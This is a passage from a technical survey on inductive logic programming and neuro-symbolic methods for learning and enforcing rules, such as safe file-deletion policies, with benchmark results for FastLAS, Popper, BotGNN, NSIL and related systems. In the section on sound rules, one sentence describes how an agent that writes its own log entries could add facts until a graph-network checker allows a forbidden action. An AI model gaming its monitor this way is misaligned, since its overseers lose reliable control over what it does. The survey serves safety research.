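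A language bias that is too narrow excludes the right rule, and penalties meant for mislabelled examples can hide this mistake. FastLAS requires users to declare negated conditions separately, so it is easy to leave out the lines for `not small` and `not temporary`. If every example has to be covered, FastLAS then reports that the task is unsatisfiable, and the user knows to look for a mistake. With penalties of 10, it instead returns one of two rules that tie for the best remaining score, 12. The rule `unsafe :- deletes` forbids clearing out temporary files, and `unsafe :- system` allows the deletion in e1.

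FastLAS can report a task as unsatisfiable even when the needed predicates are present. By default, it allows one numerical condition per rule, so D'Asaro's task with limits on both speed and weight has no solution until the user raises that number to two. The original FastLAS algorithm also reports tasks with `#neg` examples as unsatisfiable, although the newer algorithm can solve them.

A single wrong label can do a lot of damage in the file task. If someone labels e3 unsafe by mistake, `unsafe :- deletes` fits all the examples with a score of 2, so the learner loses the exception for temporary files. If someone labels e2 safe by mistake, every permitted rule that covers e1 also covers e2. With penalties of 10, the lowest-scoring such rule scores 13, whereas having no rules scores 10, so the learner loses the whole specification. Raising all the penalties equally does not help.

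Adding more conditions to the language makes this case worse. ILASP automatically permits the negated form of each condition, including `not system`. With e2 mislabelled, it could fit every example with this rule, for a score of 4:

```
unsafe :- deletes, not system, not temporary.
```

The rule exempts all system files from the ban on deletion. A reviewer would probably object to this exemption here, but might miss one like it in a longer program.

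With more data, ILP can tolerate a good deal of mislabelling. Law and colleagues reported in 2018 that ILASP3 stayed well above 90% accuracy on two artificial data sets in which 20% of the examples were mislabelled. *ANDRE*, which presents a competing method based on gradient descent, criticises classical systems, including Popper, as sensitive to label noise and laborious to set up. The 2020 version of Popper could not handle noise, but Cropper and Cerna describe the current system as able to learn from noisy data. Setting up the language bias is still laborious. Tolerating scattered errors also does not protect against consistent ones. If a labeller always marks the deletion of system files as safe, more examples will only make the wrong rule fit better.

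Unrepresentative examples can lead to wrong rules even if every label is correct. No example in the file task shows what should happen to small system files, so how the learned rule treats them depends on the learner's preference for short rules. Statistical bounds can limit how often a learned rule will be wrong, but they assume that the examples resemble the cases the rule will be applied to.

### What ILP systems can handle now

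The search for rules has become much faster for some problems. Many programs differ only in their variable names, and testing each version wastes time. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo added constraints to Popper that remove many of these duplicates. They measured how long Popper spent generating programs for one task, finding a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains.

| Variables allowed per rule | Without the constraints | With the constraints |
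|---|---|---|
| 7 | 125 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 1,411 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 9 | 3,600 seconds (the time limit) | 17 seconds |

The constraints significantly reduced total learning time on only 128 of 449 tasks and increased it on 12, with no significant difference on the rest. The tasks included visual puzzles, game rules and relations between films and actors.

Reducer saves time by skipping rules with a condition that adds nothing, either because the other conditions already imply it or because it excludes no negative examples. It was significantly faster than Popper on 96 of the 449 tasks, by an average of 28 minutes, with one processor core and a limit of one hour. Both systems found rules that were 100% accurate for the legal moves of a sliding-tile puzzle, but Reducer finished in 12 seconds, while Popper was still running after an hour because it had not yet proved that no better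 set of rules existed. A search that runs out of time can therefore return good rules, but without a guarantee that they are the best available.

A rule about one action, one file and the person who approved it needs only three variables, far fewer than in the trains experiment. Search time also depends on how many predicates the user supplies, so even a short rule can be hard to find when there are many. D'Asaro describes FastLAS as built for tasks with tens of thousands of examples, so it would suit logs of an agent's actions.

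Speed is less of a concern than accuracy on new cases. Cropper and Cerna report balanced accuracy, the average of a program's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Domain | Aleph | Popper | Reducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films and actors | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Trains | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| One-dimensional visual puzzles | 54% | 92% | 92% |
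| Game rules | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| Zendo, a game of guessing a secret rule | 53% | 84% | 84% |
| Alzheimer's data | 51% | 75% | 75% |

Cropper helped create Popper and built Reducer with Cerna, so the comparison with Aleph is not independent. The figures for the two newer systems are still informative. A program with 84% balanced accuracy is wrong in about one case in six if the two classes are equally common, which is too often for an unchecked safety rule.

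Problems that need more general reasoning remain difficult. Cerna (2026), in the slides *Inductive Logic Programming at Scale*, reports that Popper solves 22% of the training tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles whose answers people usually see almost immediately. Popper ran on one processor core with general background knowledge not tailored to each puzzle. Learning a specification is usually easier because a domain expert can choose predicates that suit the problem, but the result then depends on how well the expert chose them.

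## Learned clauses as input to a neural network

A learned rule that misjudges one case in six is too unreliable to decide alone whether an action is safe, but it can still be useful evidence. In one hybrid design, an ILP system preprocesses the data by describing each example in logical terms, and a neural network takes that description as input and makes the decision. The researchers who built the systems below mostly wanted better predictions about molecules.

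### One feature for each clause

An ordinary feed-forward network takes a fixed-length list of numbers, but logical data consist of objects and relations, whose number varies from one example to the next. Propositionalisation handles this by turning each clause into a feature that is 1 if the body of the clause holds for the example and 0 if not. Dash, Srinivasan and Baskar (2021) trace the idea to LINUS, a system from 1991, in *Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge into GNNs using Mode-Directed Inverse Entailment*.

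The two rules that tied in the file task can both become features:

| Action | `deletes, not temporary` | `deletes, not small` | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 1 | 1 | Unsafe |
| e2 | 1 | 1 | Unsafe |
| e3 | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| e4 | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| Deletes a small system file | 1 | 0 | None |
| Deletes a large temporary file | 0 | 1 | None |

The designer no longer has to choose between the rules, but the examples still don't show which one is right. Suppose a simple network multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and classifies an action as unsafe if the total is at least 0.5. With both weights at 0.4, it classifies all four examples correctly but classifies both new actions as safe. Each of those actions is unsafe under one of the rules, so the network violates both rules even though it fits all four examples.

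Deep relational machines, which Lodhi introduced in 2013, feed features defined by learned clauses into a network with several layers. CILP++, which França, Zaverucha and Garcez described in 2014, obtains a bottom clause for each example instead of searching for general rules. The bottom clause is the most specific clause that the background knowledge supports, and it lists everything that follows from that knowledge about the example. Every distinct literal in these clauses becomes a feature.

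The resulting lists can be very long. In experiments by Dash and colleagues, CILP++ produced between 18,000 and 52,000 features, most of them zero for any given example. They also tested a deep relational machine with 1,400 simpler features, which recorded only whether each background relation held. Such features lose detail, since a feature for "contains a benzene ring" has the same value whether a molecule has one ring or two.

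### From a clause to a graph

A graph neural network can take inputs of any size. Each vertex of the graph starts with a list of numbers, or vector, and updates it over several rounds by combining it with a summary of its neighbours' vectors:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\big\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of vertex $v$ after round $k$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. To classify a whole graph, the network pools the final vectors into one and passes it to a feed-forward network.

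BotGNN, which Dash and colleagues presented in 2021, turns each bottom clause into a graph for such a network. In their example, Henry is the father of Jane, and Jane is the mother of John, so Henry is a grandparent of John. The background knowledge adds that Jane is also the mother of Alice, and that fathers and mothers are parents.

The user supplies mode declarations such as `father(+person,-person)`. A plus marks a position for someone the clause has already mentioned, and a minus marks a position that may introduce someone new. Starting from Henry, Aleph can add `father(henry,jane)` and `parent(henry,jane)`. Jane is now available as a starting point, so a second step adds her children:

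```
gparent(henry,john) :-
    father(henry,jane), parent(henry,jane),
    mother(jane,john),  parent(jane,john),
    mother(jane,alice), parent(jane,alice).
```

A bottom clause can be infinitely long, so the user also limits the number of steps, here to two. An ordinary ILP system would now search this clause for a general rule and drop Alice as irrelevant. BotGNN skips that search, so its network receives facts about one example and no learned rule. Adding a learned rule to the background knowledge would make its conclusion appear in the bottom clause whenever the rule applied. Dash and colleagues mention this as a possible improvement.

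The clause becomes a graph with a vertex for each of the seven literals and each of the four people. An arrow runs from a person to a literal if the person fills a plus position in it, and from the literal to the person if the person fills a minus position. Henry therefore points to `father(henry,jane)`, which points to Jane. The graph is bipartite because every arrow joins a literal and a person.

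Dash and colleagues then simplify the graph so that standard graph networks can use it. They remove the head of the clause, which leaves six literals and four people. They also ignore the direction of the arrows and replace the labels with vectors. A literal's vector records only its predicate, and a person's vector records only that it is a person, so Henry, Jane, John and Alice all start with the same vector.

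### The drug-screening experiment

Dash and colleagues tested BotGNN on 73 datasets from the US National Cancer Institute, averaging about 3,000 compounds each. The task was to predict a compound's activity against cancer cells. The background knowledge defined almost 100 relations for rings and other chemical groups, and covered whether two structures were connected or fused. The researchers tried five kinds of graph network, training each on 70% of the compounds and testing it on the rest.

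| Compared with | Datasets where BotGNN was more accurate | Datasets where it was less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The same graph network without background knowledge | 59–63 | 1–8 |
| An earlier method that adds the relations to the atoms' labels | 52–61 | 9–11 |
| A deep relational machine | 41–51 | 16–29 |
| A feed-forward network with bottom-clause features | 58–62 | 6–11 |
| Aleph, mostly with default settings | 60–62 | 4–9 |

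BotGNN's accuracy was 5–8% higher than that of the same networks without background knowledge, across the five kinds of network. Some of that gain may have come from better access to the raw data. The networks ignored edge labels, which is where the plain molecular graphs store bond types. BotGNN's graphs include bond types as vertices, so the networks could use them. Dash and colleagues give this as a possible reason for BotGNN's lead over their earlier method, and it seems to apply to the comparison with the plain networks as well.

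The advantage over the deep relational machine was smaller, and for one kind of network it was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Dash and colleagues also warn that better-chosen features could improve the deep relational machine. Tuning mattered for Aleph too. On seven older benchmarks with tuned Aleph results, BotGNN did better on four and worse on three, including Choline, where it scored 72% against 77%. Even this comparison is biased towards BotGNN, because the researchers reported whichever of its five versions did best on the test data.

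A later system uses hypergraphs, in which an edge can join any number of vertices. Gandarela de Souza (2024), in *Hypergraph Neural Networks with Logic Clauses*, found that adding bottom clauses made hypergraph networks more accurate on all seven datasets tested. However, CILP++ gave the best result on two datasets and Aleph on three. Logical background knowledge seems to help graph networks fairly consistently, but it is much less clear that they use it better than older, simpler methods do.

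### What the encoding preserves

BotGNN partly supports the claim by Leech and colleagues that learned rules can be passed to a graph neural network without losing information. Dash and colleagues prove that a clause can be recovered exactly from the first graph they build from it.

The network, however, receives the simplified graph. Dash and colleagues note that removing the heads can make the graphs of different clauses identical, and ignoring the arrows loses more. Compare a maternal grandfather with a paternal grandmother, in families with no other relatives:

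```
gparent(a,c) :- father(a,b), mother(b,c), parent(a,b), parent(b,c).
gparent(a,c) :- mother(a,b), father(b,c), parent(a,b), parent(b,c).
```

Without heads, arrows or names, the clauses for maternal grandfather and paternal grandmother both become a chain of three people. A father link and a parent link join the middle person to one end, and a mother link and a parent link join that person to the other end. Reading one chain backwards gives the other, so the network cannot distinguish the two clauses.

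Losing the direction of edges does little harm in chemistry, because a bond has no direction and the head of a molecule's clause contains only the molecule's name and the class the network is supposed to predict. It would matter more for rules of conduct, such as a rule about who may approve whose request. Designers can avoid the loss by choosing a graph network that takes direction into account.

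### Whether a trained network follows the rule

A perfect encoding would still not determine what the network does with a rule. Researchers call a rule $r$ sound for a network $N$ if the network predicts everything the rule implies, for every possible set of facts $D$:

$$T_r(D) \subseteq T_N(D) \quad \text{for every } D.$$

Here $T_r(D)$ is the set of facts that the rule derives from $D$ in one step, and $T_N(D)$ is the set that the network predicts.

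In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) looked for sound rules in R-GCNs, a popular kind of graph network that predicts missing facts in databases of entities and relations. For some of their datasets, they chose simple rules such as "if R(x,y), then S(x,y)", added the rules' conclusions to the data and trained the network to predict a sample of facts from the resulting data. In two cases they added far more conclusions than usual, to make the rules as easy as possible to learn. The trained networks were often highly accurate, sometimes almost perfect, but no Datalog rule was sound for them.

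The reason is that these networks add up signals from all of a vertex's neighbours, and some of their weights are negative. Suppose a network gives an action 3 points for deleting an unapproved file, subtracts 0.1 for each log entry linked to the action, and forbids the action if the score is at least 1. It forbids the deletion when there are 20 log entries, but allows it when there are 21, because the score falls to 0.9. Testing only on actions with few log entries would miss this. Morris and colleagues prove that if adding facts can push an output's score down without limit, no rule for that output is sound.

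Soundness is a strict standard, and the sets of facts that break a rule may be much larger than any the network will receive in ordinary use. But an agent that writes its own log entries could add facts until the network allowed the action.

In this experiment, the networks had to learn the rules from data. Giving a network a rule's conclusion as an input should make the rule easier to follow, but the network's output still need not depend on that input, so this design guarantees nothing about the outputs.

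Stronger guarantees require restrictions on the network. When Morris and colleagues set small weights to zero during training, the networks learned more sound rules but became less accurate. *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that have no negative weights and combine signals from neighbours by adding them or taking the largest. In these networks, extra facts can never remove a prediction. The researchers can check whether a given rule is sound and can compute a Datalog program that makes exactly the same predictions as the network. They report accuracy comparable to or better than that of leading methods at filling in missing facts.

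For networks that only take the largest signal, the translation also works in the other direction. Every Datalog program whose rules have a certain tree-like shape has an exactly equivalent network, so the transfer is lossless. But the equivalence depends on particular weights, which further training can change. These networks also cannot handle exceptions such as `not temporary`, because adding the fact that a file is temporary cannot remove a prediction. The user would need to supply a separate predicate for permanent files, as with the 2020 version of Popper.

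### Rules that graph networks cannot express

Some rules are beyond a standard graph network whatever its weights. Suppose nobody may approve their own request:

```
forbidden(A) :- requested_by(A,P), approved_by(A,P).
```

Suppose Ann and Bob each request one action. In one set of records they approve their own requests, and in another they approve each other's. The rule against self-approval forbids both actions in the first set and neither in the second. A graph network whose vertices are labelled only as actions or people cannot distinguish the two sets, because in both, every action has one requester and one approver, and every person has made one request and given one approval. All the actions therefore start with the same vector and receive the same messages in every round. Adding names would separate the two sets, but what the network learned about Ann and Bob might not apply to a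 new colleague.

Tena Cucala and colleagues cite a result by Barceló and others, who showed that if a graph network can compute a condition in first-order logic, the condition can also be expressed in a more limited language, the description logic ALCQ. ALCQ can express that an action has at least two approvers of a certain kind, but not that its requester and its approver are the same person. This is a good reason to use ILP as a preprocessor, because it can evaluate the second condition and give the network the answer as a feature.

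The way a graph neural network combines signals from neighbouring nodes can limit it further. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) studied networks that average these signals and have no negative weights. Suppose such a network has to forbid any action that deletes at least one permanent file. If an action deletes 1,000 files and only one is permanent, the average signal for "permanent" is 0.001, and it approaches zero as the number of other files grows. Morris and Horrocks prove that such a network can follow the rule in every case only if it also forbids actions that delete no permanent files. In their experiments, networks that did well on test data still learned some sound rules that made no sense.

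## Learned rules as a training signal

When a network receives a rule's conclusion as an input, its output may still not depend on that conclusion. A developer can give the rule more influence by adding it to the training objective, so that training changes the weights whenever the outputs break the rule. Some systems also learn the rule and train the network together, from the same examples.

### The semantic loss

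Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, so it needs a measure of how close an output is to satisfying a rule. A logical formula is only true or false. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned formulas into such a measure. Their semantic loss, used in the shark example, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's output satisfies the rule. If the network gives label $i$ the probability $p_i$, the loss for a rule $\alpha$ is

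$$L(\alpha,p) = -\ln \sum_{x \models \alpha}\ \prod_{i:\,x_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i=0} (1-p_i).$$

The sum covers every combination of labels $x$ that satisfies the rule and treats the labels as independent. Two combinations satisfy the rule "exactly one of two labels is true", so the loss is $-\ln[p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)]$.

| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Probability that exactly one label is true | Semantic loss |
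|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |

The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, because the rule does not determine which label is right. Developers can therefore compute the loss on unlabelled examples. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues labelled only 100 images and added the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.46% to 98.38%. Much of that gain probably came from making the network's predictions more confident, since training with a general penalty on uncertainty, without any rule, gave 96.27% accuracy. When every image had a label, the rule made almost no difference, because the trained network already satisfied it.

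The loss matters more for complicated rules. In one task, the network had to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and the rule required the connections it picked to form a valid path. In another, it had to rank types of sushi by a person's taste, and the rule required a proper ranking.

| Task | Outputs that satisfy the rule, without and with the loss | Outputs that are entirely correct, without and with the loss |
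|---|---|---|
| Paths | 7.0% and 69.9% | 5.6% and 28.5% |
| Rankings | 2.7% and 55.3% | 1.0% and 13.6% |

These are large improvements, but about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule after training.

The semantic loss depends only on a rule's meaning, so two logically equivalent learned programs train the network in the same way. Methods based on fuzzy logic, which replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic, lack this property. When Xu and colleagues tried one, their first way of writing "exactly one" had the same value whatever the network predicted, so the network could not learn from it.

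### Layers that exclude violations

A constraint layer sits on top of the network and removes forbidden outputs. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, presented a widely used one. As *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* sets it out, the layer multiplies the network's probability $q(y \mid x)$ for each output by a term $c(y)$ that is zero for every forbidden output, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

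$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,c(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\,c(y).$$

If $c(y)$ is 1 for every permitted output, $Z$ is the probability that the rule holds, and the semantic loss is $-\ln Z$. For the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 in the table, the layer gives 0.97 to the first label alone, 0.03 to the second alone, and 0 to both or neither. For 0.9 and 0.9, it gives 0.5 to each label alone, so the output satisfies the rule but neither label is favored.

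Both methods have to compute $Z$. Going through every combination of labels quickly becomes impractical, since 24 labels have nearly 17 million combinations. Developers therefore compile the rule into a circuit, a compact network of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. Each evaluation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. For "exactly one of $n$ labels", this reduces the number of steps from the order of $n^2$ to $n$. For some rules, exact compilation is a hard problem. The semantic loss uses the circuit only during training, whereas the layer also needs it for every prediction. The more scalable layer in *Casper* is also meant to need no engineering for each new problem beyond writing the constraint.

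Ahmed and colleagues report that their layer never broke a constraint and was more accurate than competing methods on tasks that included pathfinding and preference learning. But the rules they used were correct. If a learned rule wrongly forbids a valid output, a network with a constraint layer can never produce that output, whatever the training data contain. With the semantic loss, which is a soft constraint, correct labels can still outweigh the faulty rule. A soft constraint therefore makes sense until people have checked a learned rule, and a hard one makes sense afterwards if the rule must always hold.

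### Training through an answer set program

NeurASP, which dates from 2020, lets developers write the rules as an answer set program. It treats a network's outputs as the probabilities of facts, such as "the first image shows a 2" (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023). Two images of digits have 100 possible pairs of values, and the probability of each pair is the product of the probabilities of its two facts. The program works out what follows from each pair. NeurASP then finds all the answer sets that agree with the training label and adjusts the network to raise their total probability, which amounts to a semantic loss for answer set programs.

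Yang and colleagues used the rules of Sudoku to train a network that fills in puzzles. It solved 66.5% of the test puzzles, compared with 29.1% for the same network trained without the rules. The researchers applied the rules only during training, so the network's answers could still break them.

They also returned to the shortest-path task and tried several sets of rules.

| Rules used in training | Predictions that form a simple path | Predictions that match the correct path |
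|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 22.4% |
| The connections form a simple path | 96.6% | 28.9% |
| The same, plus all parts connect and the path is as short as possible | 100% | 40.1% |
| The same, plus no connection that is missing from the grid | 30.1% | 22.7% |

Adding the last rule removed nearly all the gains, even though every correct answer satisfies it. Yang and colleagues explain that the rule is hard for the network to generalise because the missing connections change from one example to the next. Adding a correct clause to a learned specification may therefore make the network follow the other clauses less often.

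NeurASP lists every answer set that fits a label, which limits it to small problems. Only four pairs of digits sum to 3, but 6,000 sequences of five digits sum to 22.

### NSIL: learning the rules and the network together

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) presents NSIL, which learns the program that a user must supply to NeurASP. In one task, each training example consists of two images of digits and their sum. NSIL is given neither labels for the individual digits nor the program for addition.

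1. ILASP or FastLAS finds a first program that can produce every label in the data. The network starts with random weights.
2. NeurASP trains the network on the data once, using that program.
3. NSIL changes the weights of the symbolic learner's examples, and the learner finds a new program.
4. NSIL repeats the second and third steps for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the current program is addition and the label is 3. The digits must be (0,3), (1,2), (2,1) or (3,0), and training pushes the network towards these pairs. The strength of each push depends on the network's current predictions. Suppose the network gives the digits 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for the first image, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for the second.

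| Pair | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| (0,3) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 4% |
| (1,2) | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 77% |
| (2,1) | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 15% |
| (3,0) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 4% |

The total is 0.26, so the loss is 1.35. Training mostly strengthens the reading (1,2), which the network already favoured. If the images show a 2 and a 1, this example trains the network towards the wrong reading, and other examples have to correct it. A label of 0 helps a lot, because only (0,0) fits. Once the network recognises zeros, a label of 1 is enough to identify ones, and so on. All this depends on the program being correct.

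To correct a wrong program, NSIL creates two examples for each combination of digits and label. One requires the program to give that label for those digits, and the other requires it not to. Their weights act as penalties in the learner's score. For digits $Z$ to which the current program assigns the label $y$, the weights are

$$W^{+} = C(Z,y), \qquad W^{-} = \frac{F(y)}{n(y)} - C(Z,y),$$

with both kept between 0 and 100. $F(y)$ is the percentage of training examples labelled $y$ that the whole system gets wrong, and $n(y)$ is the number of digit combinations to which the program assigns $y$. $C(Z,y)$ is the network's average confidence, as a percentage, in the examples labelled $y$ that it reads as $Z$.

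In an example from Cunnington and colleagues, a wrong program assigns 3 to (0,4), (1,2) and (2,3). The system is wrong on 95% of the examples labelled 3, and the network classifies all of them as (1,2) with 75% confidence.

| Digits | Weight for giving the label 3 | Weight against giving the label 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 75 | 95/3 − 75, raised to 0 |
| (0,4) | 0 | 95/3, or about 32 |
| (2,3) | 0 | 95/3, or about 32 |

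The next program will therefore score better if it keeps 3 for (1,2) and drops it for the other two pairs. If the program is already addition, and the system gets 5% wrong while the network is 98% confident, then each correct pair has a weight of 98 for it and 0 against it. These weights support keeping the program.

The symbolic learner uses the network's confidence as evidence when it learns the program, and the program then trains the network, so a confident mistake can reinforce itself. Cunnington and colleagues tried giving confidence less weight in two tasks, but full weight worked best in both. In one of them, the learned program kept changing from round to round when they ignored confidence altogether.

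### What NSIL achieved and what it was given

The first family of tasks was cumulative arithmetic, in which the system had to learn a recursive program to add or multiply a sequence of digits. NSIL trained on sequences of two to five digits and then added up 100 digits with an average error of 3.96. Meta_Abd, an earlier system from *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (Dai and Muggleton, 2020), had an average error of 6.59.

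The second family used two digits and included addition and Even9Plus. In Even9Plus, the answer is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus nine otherwise. NSIL learned the correct program, which has one rule for each case and uses `not` in the second rule.

The third family was the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. Given several sets, the system had to decide whether it could choose at most two elements so that every set contained at least one of them. Images of digits or clothes represented the elements, and the only labels were yes and no.

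The main baselines for the last two families were purely neural, including concept bottleneck models, which are networks with an intermediate layer meant to represent concepts. NSIL was more accurate than all of these baselines but trained more slowly. Cunnington and colleagues also compared NSIL with two systems that were given more information. NeurASP was given the correct program, while FF-NSL learns the program but uses a network trained on labelled concepts.

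| Task | NSIL | Correct program given | Labelled concepts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, all the data | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Addition, 5% of the data | 87.8% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Even9Plus, all the data | 98.2% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| Even9Plus, 5% of the data | 95.1% | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| Hitting set, images of digits | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Hitting set, images of clothes | 87.5% | 89.8% | 88.2% |

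With enough data, NSIL lost very little by having to learn both parts. The hitting set results are the most relevant to safety rules because people usually label an action only as safe or unsafe. A yes-or-no label gives little information about the concepts behind it. In a variant of the task, the network could sometimes misclassify an image and the final label would still be correct.

NSIL still needed a good deal of information in advance, including the full list of concepts, such as the digits 0 to 9, and the predicates and functions that could appear in the program. For the hitting set problem, the input also specified which image belonged to which set. For Even9Plus, the supplied predicates included `even` and `plus_nine`, so the learner only had to combine them. Cunnington and colleagues tested how much this mattered by adding alternatives.

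| What the learner could use for Even9Plus | Time to reach the right program |
|---|---|
| `+`, `=`, `even`, `not even`, `plus_nine` | 8 minutes |
| The same, with `−`, `×` and `÷` | 9 minutes |
| The first list, with `plus_one` to `plus_eight` | 15 minutes |
| All of these | 16 hours |

NSIL found the right program every time, but a designer who is unsure which predicates matter could face a very long search. For the hitting set problem with images of clothes, it took 2 to 15 minutes, depending on the predicates supplied.

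In all these tasks, the network only identifies the concepts, and the learned program computes the answer from them. The answer always follows from the program, but it may be wrong if the network misidentifies a concept in an image. The program can also change after every round, so a reviewer has no fixed specification to approve before training begins.

### Meta_Abd and NeuralFastLAS

Meta_Abd trains the network on a single reading of each example. It proposes a program, finds the combinations of digits that would give the right label under that program, and picks the most probable one as the reading. If three digits must sum to 6 and the network assigns high probability to 2 and 3 for the first two, the third must be 1, and the network trains on that image as a 1. Dai and Muggleton score each pairing of a program and a reading by multiplying the reading's probability by a factor that favours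 short programs. The choice of program and the choice of reading depend on each other. The digits 1, 2 and 3 have both a sum and a product of 6, so that example cannot show which operation is right.

Committing to one reading is risky while the network is still inaccurate, because the network then trains on its own mistakes. Dai and Muggleton found that Meta_Abd could get stuck this way, especially when learning sums. First training the network on one labelled example of each digit raised its accuracy on single digits from 95.3% to 98.1%. This takes little labelling, so a developer who can label a few concepts should probably do so. Meta_Abd can learn recursive programs and invent predicates, but it cannot learn rules with `not`.

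Like FastLAS, *NeuralFastLAS* first builds a small set of candidate rules. It then trains the network with a semantic loss that covers all the candidates, while learning a probability for each rule. It chooses a program only after this training, selecting the shortest rules that best fit the network's predictions. NeuralFastLAS does each symbolic step once, whereas NSIL and Meta_Abd repeat their symbolic search in every round.

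The experiments used images of three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$, along with Even9Plus. The table gives average accuracy and training time over ten runs.

| Task | Meta_Abd | NSIL | NeuralFastLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b+c$ | 33.0%, 245 minutes | 8.0%, 18 minutes | 96.3%, 0.8 minutes |
| $a \times b+c$ | 93.8%, 32 minutes | 86.4%, 47 minutes | 96.5%, 1.7 minutes |
| $a \times b \times c$ | 94.5%, 53 minutes | 96.2%, 25 minutes | 96.8%, 7.2 minutes |
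| Even9Plus | Not able to learn it | 79.9%, 14 minutes | 97.7%, 0.3 minutes |

NSIL failed on $a+b+c$ because it has to choose a program before the network has learned anything. Other formulas, such as $a \times a+b$, can also produce every total from 0 to 27. If NSIL starts with one of these, the network learns to misread the digits to fit that formula. The network identified only 12.2% of digits correctly on this task, barely better than guessing. NSIL's results on Even9Plus also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, although Cunnington and colleagues had reported about 98%. Alessandra Russo worked on both systems, so this is unlikely to be a hostile comparison. Anyone who learns a specification this way should repeat the process with different starting weights and check that it produces the same rules.

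With a larger set of operations, Meta_Abd and NSIL timed out on the arithmetic tasks, while NeuralFastLAS still reached 96.1% on $a+b+c$. Like FastLAS, NeuralFastLAS cannot learn recursive rules, so it cannot solve the cumulative tasks.

*NeuralFastLAS* also includes a proof that the system returns a correct program if the network is accurate enough. For $|E|$ examples and a correct program of $|H^*|$ literals, the network has to give the true concepts of every input a probability of at least

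$$\frac{e^{|E||H^*|}}{1+e^{|E||H^*|}}.$$

With only 10 examples and a program of three literals, the required probability is about one part in ten trillion below 1, which no realistic network achieves. The system learned correct programs in the experiments without meeting this condition, so the evidence for its reliability comes from those experiments.

### Rules written by language models

A language model can also write the rules. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (October 2026) tests 11 open-weight language models on 18 tasks, including Sudoku, driving scenes and digit arithmetic. Each model translated a plain-language description of the constraint into a logical formula. The researchers then compared the outputs that this formula permits with those that an expert's formula permits, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

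The best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.79 over different prompts and output formats. With the best combination of prompt and format, it wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of these were exactly equivalent to the expert's. Two smaller models did worse: olmo3-32b-think failed to provide a usable formula for six tasks, and qwen3-8b for seven. More detailed descriptions raised the average F1 score across all the models from 0.33 to 0.46.

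When the researchers put the usable formulas into constraint layers, the networks performed nearly as well as with the experts' formulas. The average difference in F1 was less than 0.03. Some individual differences reached 0.09 even though the two formulas were equivalent, so something other than the formulas' meaning must have caused them.

Formulas that were too loose did little harm. One formula for finding routes on a map permitted 75% more outputs than it should have, but F1 fell by only 0.03. The network had presumably learned from the data to avoid most of the extra outputs. This may not hold for a safety rule if the training data contain few examples of the behaviour the rule should have excluded. Formulas that were too strict could do more damage. One of qwen3-8b's formulas for a visual puzzle permitted only 2% of the valid outputs, and F1 fell by 0.11.

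These results weaken the case for a symbolic learner when someone can describe the rule in words. Writing a paragraph is easier than labelling examples and setting up a language bias, and stronger models than those tested may make fewer mistakes. But the 2021 proposal was meant for cases where people can recognise safe behaviour without being able to define it, so a language model would have no description to translate. The test also gave every model the names and meanings of the variables, so someone still had to choose the predicates.

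Labelled examples are useful even when a language model writes the rule. In the experiments, researchers could compare each formula with an expert's, but a developer who needs a language model to write the rule usually won't have an expert's formula. For example, a model could formalise the instruction "do not delete files that people might need" as a ban on all deletions, a ban that exempts temporary files, or a ban that exempts small files. The four labelled file actions would rule out the total ban, and a fifth could distinguish between the two exemptions.

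## Learned task automata and rules for reinforcement learning agents

An agent that acts over many steps often needs rules about the order of events, such as fetching coffee before going to the office. A constraint on a single output cannot express such rules. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward for its actions. ILP can learn the order of events in a task from the agent's own attempts, and the learned rules then determine the reward.

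### A coffee errand as an automaton

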